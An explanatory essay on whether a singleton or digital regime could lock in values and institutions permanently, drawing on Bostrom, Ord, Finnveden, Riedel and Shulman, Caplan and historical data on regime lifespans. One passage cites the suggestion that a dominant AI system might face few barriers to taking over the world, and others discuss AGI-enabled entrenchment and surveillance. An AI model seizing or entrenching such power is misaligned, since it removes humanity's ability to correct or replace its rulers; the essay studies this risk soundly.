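# Permanent lock-in of values and institutions: whether a singleton or a digital regime could last forever, and whether it could be undone

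## What is a singleton, and what counts as lock-in?

Permanent lock-in is the idea that some basic feature of civilisation, such as who governs it or what its rulers value, could stop changing for millions of years, or for as long as civilisation lasts. The oldest writing is about 5,500 years old, so no law or creed has a record of lasting anywhere near that long, and most governments fall far sooner. Since the early 2000s, a small number of philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether future technology could make such permanence possible. Some think that a world government, or a society running on computers, could keep its rulers, laws or values in place more or less indefinitely. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, expect values to drift and rivals to appear whatever the rulers do.

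Two terms run through the whole debate, "singleton" and "lock-in". Writers often use them together, but they mean different things.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that taxed the whole planet but could not stop a well-armed conspiracy would therefore not be a singleton, and neither would a secret power that could defeat any challenger but could not set borders.

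The agency can be almost anything. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, would qualify if nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind that had moved onto a computer, enhanced itself to the same level and taken over the world.

Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and he counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency. The other is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose its followers must favour one another, in trade for instance. While the code has few followers, they gain little from this. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, outsiders lose by staying out, so they join out of self-interest until the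 code is universal. If the code is also detailed enough to give world society common goals, the result is a singleton.

This uses the word "agency" very broadly. According to Bostrom, the examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce a result that is bad for all of them. Such problems include arms races and a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone wanted. A singleton need not resemble a large bureaucracy. Its inhabitants could pursue conflicting aims, as people do in a liberal democracy, and choose the singleton's goals through elected representatives. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it day to day.

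A world government, on the other hand, is not always a singleton. Bostrom excludes a government of Earth if there are independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. A government that controlled all of Earth would still be a singleton if it had a Mars colony that took its orders, but it would stop being one if the colony broke away, even if nothing had changed on Earth. The colony would then be a second agency at the top level, which Earth did not control and might be unable to stop from arming. Agencies so far apart that neither can ever affect the other can each be a singleton in their own region, so the universe might hold many of them. A government might also not know whether it was a singleton, since there could be aliens within reach that it had not detected.

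The definition of a singleton leaves open how long it or its policies last. A world republic that reversed its policies at every election would still be a singleton, even though very little would be locked in. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be perpetually stable, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

### Two definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. He classifies existential catastrophes, events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, by the kind of bad future humanity might get locked into: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or a world stuck in a terrible form of civilisation. *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, similarly describes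 a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in differently. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if how it would turn out in the long run was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction fits this definition. So does a future close to the opposite of a singleton, in which many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

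Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer, who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict the weather or the DNA of future people. This separates an institution's instability from our ignorance about it. An institution with an even chance of falling in each century is unstable, since its chance of lasting a thousand years is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If people today cannot tell whether an institution is almost unbreakable or quite fragile, they may give it a 50% chance of being very stable. That 50% reflects their ignorance rather than the institution's chance of falling in each century.

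The three reject Ord's wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. Suppose engineers build AI police officers whose strongest preference is that the constitution stay as it is. The officers have the weapons and could impose an amendment, but they will never want to. Whether amendment is possible depends on whether one treats their preferences as a fixed part of the situation or as something they could set aside. One can estimate whether the constitution will change without answering that question.

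The two definitions differ on a society that could easily change its mind but almost certainly will not. Suppose a society has argued for a thousand years about whether parents may design their children's characters, and has banned it. Opponents still publish freely, and a simple majority could repeal the ban next week, but everyone has heard the arguments many times and repeal is very unlikely. This is not lock-in on Ord's definition, because change would be easy, but on the other definition it became lock-in once the outcome was no longer in serious doubt.

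Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit it is a drawback that their definition puts the thoughtful society in the same class as a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess about how everyone should live. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), sees the same feature as an advantage, because he thinks some of the central cases are those in which powerful people could revise their opinions and reshape society but never do. He seems right about how long a regime would last, since a dictator who could resign but never does rules for as long as one who cannot. But the ability to change course matters a good deal more to whether a lock-in would be a disaster, and Ord's wording takes that ability into account.

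Even so, Ord's wording doesn't easily fit one of his own categories. According to a survey of definitions by Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to leave, dystopias that a small group enforces on the rest, and dystopias that people want because they are misguided. The third kind persists because people want it, so "almost impossible to change" describes it only if desires count as a barrier.

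MacAskill points out that the uncertainty definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary cases where early events influence later ones. The definition also allows a locked-in society to keep changing. A society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust could count as locked in. Lock-in could also occur if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, even if the winner's system of government then changed dramatically, as long as the far future still depended on which country had won.

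The requirement of earlier uncertainty excludes many trivial cases. Formation Research omits it and counts as lock-in any feature that stays the same, within reasonable error bounds, for a long time. By that definition the pyramids of Giza qualify, since they have stood for some 4,500 years, and the group needs a separate class of "neutral" lock-ins for things such as the temperature of the Earth.

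### Values, institutions and stasis

In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, applies "lock-in" both to who holds power in a society and to which religion or ideology prevails there. He calls the opposite "dynamism". A society's rulers can change while its ideology stays the same, and vice versa, so an argument that one could last may not show that the other could.

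Value lock-in concerns the aims of those who hold power. In the global version that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define, powerful actors might at first adopt any of many different values. Later they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values outside it. Ordinary people may still hold other values, and the powerful may still disagree within the narrower range. Value lock-in also doesn't require a singleton. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), distinguishes two processes that could lead to it. One power could take over the world and prevent any deviation, or competition among many parties could gradually make the "fittest" values the most common.

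Institutional lock-in concerns who rules, or the rules by which a society makes decisions. An immortal dictator who adopted a new philosophy every century would be a case of institutional lock-in without value lock-in. Values can also be locked in without institutions, as when a creed outlives every government that professes it. MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does, and he includes values that contain a method for revising them. Finnveden and his co-authors think a future institution could preserve goals as different as guaranteeing that all major decisions will be democratic and guaranteeing reverence for one religion. The democratic guarantee fixes a procedure and leaves voters free to want almost anything, including changes in other laws.

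"Lock-in" also has a narrower meaning that has little to do with rulers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a study of what happens when people and AI systems defer to each other's opinions, defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. That belief could be a simple factual error.

Stasis goes much further than any of these, because almost all social and technical change stops. Lock-in does not require stasis, since a regime could fix its constitution for ever and still let science, art and fashion change. But stasis makes the rulers' task easier, because little happens that would make anyone reconsider. This is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a static civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth. If technology stopped too early, however, such a civilisation might have no means of leaving before the planet became uninhabitable.

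Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. The same three authors also count a global value lock-in that ends sooner, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is. Their example lasts a billion years, until humanity's descendants meet aliens.

An argument that a regime could last for millions of years falls well short of showing that it could last for ever, and a good objection to "for ever" may not rule out millions of years. MacAskill's *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* (2022) gives about 500 million years as a cautious figure for how much longer humans could live on Earth, and roughly a hundred trillion years for the age of star formation. A regime that survived for ten million years would have lasted some 1,800 times as long as writing has existed so far, but for only 2% of those 500 million years.

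### AGI, digital people and the intelligence explosion

Most of the recent arguments for lock-in assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only roughly human-level AI because they do not think their argument needs superintelligence. They do not claim that a very stable regime would be feasible as soon as AGI exists, since AI with the right stabilising characteristics might take longer to develop. Every government so far has depended on human soldiers, police and officials, but with AGI a government could do without them.

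A digital person is a mind like a human's that runs as software. An emulation, or "em", is a digital person copied from a particular human brain. Digital people would not have to age or die, and they could make copies of themselves. Karnofsky notes that whoever controlled the server they ran on could monitor and control everything about them. A digital regime is a government whose rulers, enforcers or whole population run as software.

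The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in 1966, and MacAskill reproduces it in his *End Notes*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Hanson, who is sceptical of such scenarios, calls them "foom".

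The explosion matters here because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. Karnofsky suggests that developers who were first by a few months might in effect be several centuries ahead in science and technology, which could be enough to consolidate power on Earth without anyone else's consent. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), therefore treat a period of enormous change as a time when regimes could entrench themselves and then last extremely long.

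## Does a singleton have to be permanent or unchanging?

Bostrom's definition of a singleton leaves open whether it would last, and even a permanent singleton could allow a great deal of change. Both points are easy to miss because the features that make a singleton attractive to him might also make it hard to get rid of. *What is a Singleton?* spends five paragraphs on whether a singleton will form and two sentences on whether it would last.

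### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question, though he thinks the hypothesis "more likely true than not". He first points to a historical trend: hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and then nation states, and the modern world has added regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues far enough, it ends with a single agency at the top.

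People would also have reasons to want a singleton. Some problems may have no solution while many independent powers share the top level of decision-making, including arms races and the wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson's model predicts. One state or small group might also get hold of a decisive technology and use it to take what belongs to everyone else. The winner might well become a singleton itself, but Bostrom thinks one set up beforehand could have shared the gains more fairly. He also suggests that unchecked competition could push the evolution of our descendants in a direction nobody wants.

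If such problems grew worse or more obvious, support for a singleton might build gradually, and a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations each came out of a world war. A singleton could also form without consent if one power got far enough ahead in artificial intelligence, or in molecular nanotechnology (building things with atomic precision), to prevent anyone else from catching up. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, but he expects cryptography to make centralised kinds harder to establish. He also allows that people who think the disadvantages are too great might resist successfully.

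He then says that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", which could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to stop internal challenges from emerging. This is a good deal weaker than the claim that a singleton will form. Someone who gives the singleton hypothesis a 60% chance, and thinks a singleton would have a 30% chance of being permanent if it formed, should give a permanent singleton only an 18% chance.

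### Does history point towards a singleton?

The number of states has risen steeply since 1945, which seems to count against the historical argument. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193 members. Some of the increase came from countries that already existed but didn't join at first, including Germany, Japan and several neutral countries, but most of it came from the break-up of empires.

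Over a longer period the picture is less clear. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) introduces a register of 482 sovereign states that existed between 1816 and 2016. Only about 200 exist today, so most of those states have disappeared. Colonial empires absorbed many small states in the nineteenth century, and the empires broke up in the twentieth. The count also varies between lists. An earlier version of the register had 363 states, and the later one includes many that are missing from the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*, the list most researchers use.

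Bostrom could reply that his trend concerns the highest level at which people organise, not the number of units below it. A former colony that joins the United Nations and trades under common rules fits the trend even though it adds to the number of states. This reply is fair, but it makes the trend much less relevant, because a singleton needs control and most international bodies have very little. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it suspects of building a bomb but cannot use force against it.

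Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Living things have also tended to form larger units, from single cells to animals to ant colonies, but no organism has come to include all the others. A trend towards larger units could stop at two or three. The last step may be harder than those before it, since many past unions formed against a common enemy and a world union would have no outsiders to unite against. Kenneth Silber, in Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024), doubts that the trend will get as far as a single world union. He expects space colonies and technologically altered kinds of people to go their own ways, and he notes that religious sects have split more often than they have merged.

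In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) warned against using passing trends in international affairs to judge whether a singleton will form, because new technologies may change the conditions that shape politics. That seems right, but it also counts against extrapolating from chiefdoms and city-states. The case for a singleton then depends mostly on the idea that some technology will give one power an overwhelming lead.

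The precedents are mixed. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump today could take a country the size of China or the United States from 15% to something like 95%. But growth might speed up in several countries at nearly the same time, and a much poorer country can still be dangerous to attack. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

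The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to take over the world. Ben Walker's article *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), attributes this to distinctively human considerations and suggests that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. The precedent is therefore less reassuring about AI systems than about human governments.

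### What a singleton removes

In a divided world, other states limit the damage that one bad government can do. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors can overtake it, and some may invade or intervene. Its people can leave. Inventions made elsewhere reach it eventually, and its reformers can cite more successful countries as examples. Millions of East Germans moved west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and in 1990 East German voters chose parties that promised to join the richer West Germany. If East Germany had governed the whole world, its people would have had no other state to flee to or join.

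A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom sees this as the main disadvantage of singletons, because the whole civilisation goes bad when a singleton does, whereas the rest of the world can carry on when a single state goes bad. He also mentions the extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger that someone might try to create a singleton by force while other powers could still fight back. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous in some situations.

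He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the main risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies and regions, so that people could compare them and perhaps move between them. But these regions would exist only because the singleton let them. If the central government went bad, it could close the borders between them or make them all alike. If the regions were strong enough to prevent this, the centre could not stop every internal threat, so the world would no longer be a singleton.

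People inside a singleton may still be able to correct its mistakes, though. Voters could remove a government, courts could overrule it and officials could refuse its orders. A world republic with honest elections would still have its own means of changing course, even without the example of better-run countries. A world dictatorship would lose the outside pressures and have very little to replace them.

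### How a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom also thinks a singleton is useful because it is free from competition. In the 2004 paper he imagines a society of uploads, his word for emulations. Some of them save effort by hiring specialist software for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Others enjoy keeping their whole minds, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient, and over time the first group outcompetes them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, people stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive work. Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to assume evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he doesn't predict either one.

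One remedy would be to prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from arising. Checking each copy against the original could eliminate almost all random mutations. But minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine with one another, and the results may be impossible to predict. To be safe, a society might have to ban all personal experimentation and social reorganisation. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves as often as possible and give up leisure to do it.

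He prefers to change which ways of life are profitable. A government could tax people who outsource their mental functions and subsidise those who don't, while banning only the most dangerous types. A single country could not keep this up for long. Suppose two countries start equal and the taxes slow one country's growth from 3% a year to 2%. After 500 years, the other country's economy would be about 130 times as large. Among uploads, who could reproduce almost instantly, the same thing might happen far sooner. A singleton has no rival to outgrow it, so it can tolerate the inefficiency for as long as it likes.

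But this works only if the singleton lasts. If it broke up after a thousand years, competition would start again among the pieces. Bostrom therefore says that a singleton would need to regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise. He wants permanence here, but he admits at the end of the paper that creating a singleton could raise other risks, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes "global and permanent".

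### Permanence in Bostrom's later work

Bostrom counts a stable, repressive world regime among the possible existential catastrophes. It is so serious because it would last. A cruel government that fell after fifty years would be terrible, but it would not settle humanity's future.

By 2019 he had a further argument for strong global institutions, based on what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. This is the idea that some future invention might make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless governments changed a great deal. States would need to stop nearly every individual who tried to use the invention, and some global authority would need to restrain the states. As an extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates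 that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

The argument doesn't require a full singleton, only a global authority that can resolve the most dangerous conflicts. That authority could leave states alone on everything else. But Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He suggests dividing control of the surveillance system among several independent parties, all of whom would have to agree before anyone could use it. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

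Surveillance good enough to catch every would-be mass murderer would also be good enough to catch most conspirators against the government. In the 2005 paper, he suggested that this technology might make a singleton perpetually stable. People could build it only to survive a dangerous invention, and a later government could then use it to make its regime permanent.

Bostrom's most recent papers deal with nearer-term questions. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that corporations with shareholders in many countries should develop AGI within a framework set by governments. He intends this arrangement mainly for the near term or a transitional stage, not as a lasting world order. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when developing superintelligence would best serve the interests of people who already exist. This leaves out most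 of the people who would live under a permanent regime.

### Does permanence follow?

The definition requires the power to prevent any threat, which is close to durability. If rebels overthrow a world government, either it was never a singleton or it had stopped being one by the time they won. No threat ever overthrows a singleton, but this is true only by definition, and we can't infer from it how long any real government would last. A government that can defeat every challenger this year may lose that ability later, perhaps because its guards change their minds or its equipment wears out.

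A singleton could also end without any threat. A democratic world republic might vote to dissolve itself into independent countries, even if it had the power to crush any rebellion. A dictator might lose interest in ruling. A singleton would be permanent only if some mechanism kept it both able and willing to keep power. Bostrom's remark about surveillance and mind control mostly concerns ability. Mind control might also help with willingness, if the rulers applied it to themselves or their successors.

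Bostrom offers a more detailed mechanism for a singleton that has spread through the galaxy and could not quickly punish a rebellious colony thousands of light years away. He suggests that it send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, one of which would require them to pass the same desire on to their descendants. Safety standards would rise as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could also put off colonising widely until it had the technology to do this.

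However, a risk that approaches zero is not always enough to prevent defection forever. Suppose the chance that some colony defects is 1/2 in the first generation and, if none has defected before, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The risk approaches zero, but so does the chance of getting through *n* generations without a defection, which is 1/(*n* + 1), so some colony will eventually defect. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is an even chance that no colony ever defects. The combined risk across all colonies therefore has to fall fast enough, even as their number keeps growing.

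Assadi argues that even a very long-lived world government might not decide the future. If one ruled for a million years and then split into competing states, it would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will stay habitable, and competition could shape the rest.

Assadi also describes how a world of competing powers, with no singleton, could become permanently stable. In the past, new technology kept changing which practices gave a society an advantage. Industry, for example, transformed the farming societies that had earlier displaced hunter-gatherers. If technology eventually stopped advancing, the practices that worked best at that level might remain dominant indefinitely, even if almost no one would have chosen them.

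### Does permanence mean that nothing changes?

Bostrom has never described the singleton as uniform, as his examples of elected leaders and conflicting aims show. While still looking for a good definition, he wrote in a mailing-list message that its goal might be to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion (Bostrom 1998). In the 2005 paper he adds that a machine singleton might make its population more diverse if this served its purposes. He has also suggested that a singleton could strictly limit its own power, for instance to upholding certain treaty rules.

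He thinks such a singleton could still be stable because it can allow experiments and keep the ability to step in later if one threatens its constitution. This is a good reason to think that a lasting regime need not freeze everything, but it holds only if the singleton notices the danger while it is still the stronger party. Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads might double in a matter of days. A hostile group of 1,000 that doubled every two days would number over a billion after 40 days, if it could find enough computers to run on. A singleton would therefore have to either watch very closely or restrict copying.

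If voters can change anything about a singleton, including whether it continues to exist, it is permanent only if they never want to end it. A constitution could instead forbid just a few things, such as secession and private armies, and leave the rest to the voters. The population's language, religion, economy and even biology might then change beyond recognition over a million years while the ban on secession stayed in force.

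But enforcing the ban would not necessarily protect the elections. To find every private army, the republic would need extensive surveillance and an unbeatable police force, and whoever controlled these could cancel the next vote without ending the singleton. A lasting democratic singleton therefore needs some means of keeping its rulers from abolishing democracy, in addition to whatever keeps the singleton in existence.

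## Why have regimes that wanted to last forever not lasted?

Rulers have tried to found permanent regimes since ancient times. According to the historian Sima Qian, the First Emperor of China decreed in 221 BC that his heirs should number themselves Second Emperor, Third Emperor and so on for ten thousand generations. His dynasty, the Qin, fell about fifteen years later. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. These failures are strong evidence against permanent lock-in if their causes persist, but much weaker evidence if technology can remove those causes.

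### What brought past regimes down

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have drawn up one list of causes, and Karnofsky has drawn up another. Together the lists cover foreign intervention, the death of rulers and the passing of generations, new technology, rebellion, weak control, natural disasters and the wish to improve things. A regime can fall to several of these at once, and Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that their list is complete.

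The Third Reich fell because foreign armies conquered Germany. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it, as when foreign pressure helped to bring down Japan's military government in 1868. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a different example from Japan, which they say almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. This example is a poor one. Enomoto traces most English-language accounts of it to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and notes that Japanese historians reject the book's account because both samurai and villagers kept their guns. Villagers mainly used them to scare or kill animals that damaged crops, but from the 1840s, before the Americans came, fear of masterless samurai and other disorderly people led villagers to treat guns as weapons again.

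When a ruler dies, the next one may want something else. Stalin spent decades killing or imprisoning possible opponents, yet his successors soon released most of his slave labourers. In democracies the change is more gradual, as new generations of voters replace old ones.

New technology can favour new values or help them spread. The Catholic Church had contained many medieval heresies, but after 1517 printers produced Luther's pamphlets faster than the authorities could burn them.

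Rebels can win when the regime's own forces change sides. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Rebels can also win against a loyal army if they are strong enough. A government with perfectly obedient machine soldiers would have to worry only about rebels strong enough to defeat its army.

Many governments have also controlled much less than they claimed. After a great rebellion in the 750s, China's Tang emperors let some provincial generals keep their own armies and taxes, and in 907 one such general deposed the last emperor. Natural disasters can weaken such governments further. Drought and famine in northern China swelled the rebel armies that took Beijing from the Ming dynasty in 1644, though the dynasty was also short of money and at war with the Manchus.

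Finally, some governments change because they want to do better. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping kept the Communist Party in power but abandoned many of the values and policies it had held under Mao. Karnofsky thinks this motive could weaken in a very advanced society, because there might be little left to improve.

### Caplan on totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the problem of succession in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature, from ordinary dictatorships, which have often been durable. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and he asks whether this was inevitable or an accident. The evidence is limited because the Soviet bloc collapsed more or less together and so counts as a single case.

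Caplan thinks these regimes ended mostly by accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and might have ruled for life if he had fought fewer wars, as his generals would have preferred. This is not wholly convincing, because conquest in the east was one of the Nazis' main aims, and a Hitler content with peace would have been a very different ruler. Caplan is more convincing on Stalin and Mao, who both ruled until they died. He points out that their power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved, and that reform came later, when conditions were better. So economic failure alone can't explain why the system ended. In his view, new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

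Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralised the party. The men who removed him stopped public discussion of those crimes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 it was hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and the party chose Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan believes the Politburo could have avoided this by considering only hard-liners. He wrote on Econlib in 2010 that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

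The Soviet economic system survived several changes of leader. According to the Hoover Institution, the people who could have changed it chose to keep it from 1930 to 1985, making only cosmetic reforms. There were five handovers from Stalin's death to Gorbachev's appointment, and only the last led to collapse. This fits the idea that each handover risks bringing in a leader who will change the system. If every new leader had a 10% chance of being a serious reformer, a regime would more likely than not get one within seven handovers.

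Caplan thinks the heirs lost faith mainly because richer and freer countries existed next door, and senior officials were the people most likely to see them. A regime could avoid this exposure by shutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it would have no neighbours to envy or fall behind. Stagnation might even help it, because officials would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes were dangerous. Caplan thinks a world of a few totalitarian states, like the one in Orwell's *1984*, could also be fairly stable, as long as none of them split up and produced a country that liberalised.

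Caplan expects surveillance to do less to keep a regime in power than one might think. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid, and the main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep such sceptics out, drugs might make people docile, and a leader who never aged would rarely need a successor. But Caplan concedes that technology has also worked against such regimes, since fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.

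Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. With cheap genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents keep control of the technology and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. The number of countries changes his estimate far more, to 0.1% if it does not fall and 25% if it falls to one.

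These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Nearly all of the 5% must come from futures with only one country, so Caplan seems to give those futures about a 20% chance, since a quarter of 20% is 5%. But he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, his overall figure should be above 12.5%, unless he meant a loose union that left separate countries in place.

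### Would dictators who never aged rule forever?

Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was an 80% chance Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had found a way to stop ageing. The next guest, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, disagreed. He had used a database of political leaders to model how much age adds to their risk of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, the average dictator's rule lengthened by only about four years, from roughly 12 to 16. Most dictators lose power to the ambitious people around them, and relatively few die of old age in office.

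The average reign may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because a permanent world dictatorship needs only one ruler who never loses power. If one unageing dictator in fifty held on for a thousand years, that alone would raise the average by about twenty years. Sandberg's model shows no sign of such long reigns, but no dictator in his data ruled for longer than a human lifetime, so the model is little evidence of what a ruler with centuries of experience would do.

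*When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, concludes that most changes of leader create openings for regime change, but that a death in office does not. This is compatible with most of what Caplan says. The Soviet and Chinese Communist Parties kept power after Stalin and Mao died, but their new leaders wanted different things. A dictator's death may therefore threaten the lock-in of his values much more than the survival of his regime.

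Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders' average age has stayed at about 55. He attributes the difference partly to democratic institutions, which regularly replace leaders whatever their health.

### How long do states and constitutions last?

Whether regimes become safer as they age matters for lock-in. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 became neither more nor less likely to end as they went on. However long an emperor had ruled, there was about an even chance that the reign would end within the next ten years.

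Empires may follow the same pattern over longer periods. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans, which averaged about 220 years, fitted a constant annual risk of ending. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their average lifespan was 298 years, half lasted more than 210, and a constant risk again fitted well. Ciliberti suggests that empires gain no advantage from age because they must keep adapting to competitors. If so, the finding may not apply to a singleton, which has no competitors.

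In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest several possible reasons, including growing inequality and environmental damage.

Measured lifespans depend heavily on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes one of the two collections that Scheffer and colleagues used. In it, the end of a state may be a total collapse, a coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp left out Elam, in what is now Iran, and Venice because their dates or status as states were too uncertain, though both are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's list. Still, neither Scheffer and colleagues nor Ciliberti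 found that states grow safer with age, as a fragile regime would have to do to become permanent.

Constitutions are more fragile than states. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts their average lifespan since 1789 at 17 years, and *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that only half last more than nineteen. The risk of a constitution ending seems to fall somewhat as it ages. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), an I-CONnect blog post on the same research, reports that the annual risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. Those rates don't fit easily with the nineteen-year figure, since even a steady 27 in 1,000 would leave half of all constitutions in force after 25 years. But on any of these figures, few constitutions last a century.

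Norway's constitution is one of the exceptions, having survived for two centuries. In a paper reported in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to how easily Norwegians can amend it, and warn that a constitution that is too rigid "will force its subjects to replace it". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to lock in a set of laws, because the document survived through changes to its contents.

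### Confucianism and the Catholic Church

Some creeds and churches have lasted much longer than any constitution. The video channel A Happier World presents Confucianism as a great example of value lock-in. The Qin dynasty suppressed it along with other rival schools, but it recovered after the Qin fell, and later dynasties generally embraced it until 1912, although several Tang emperors favoured Buddhism or Daoism. Its core persisted for some two thousand years: classic texts, duties to parents and rulers, and the belief that studying those texts prepared a man to govern.

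The interpretation of the Confucian texts changed a good deal. In the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi reworked the tradition, partly in answer to Buddhism, and from the fourteenth century candidates in the examinations for government posts had to follow his commentaries. The examinations gave ambitious families a reason to keep studying the classics. The government abolished the examinations in 1905, and Confucianism lost its official position within a few years.

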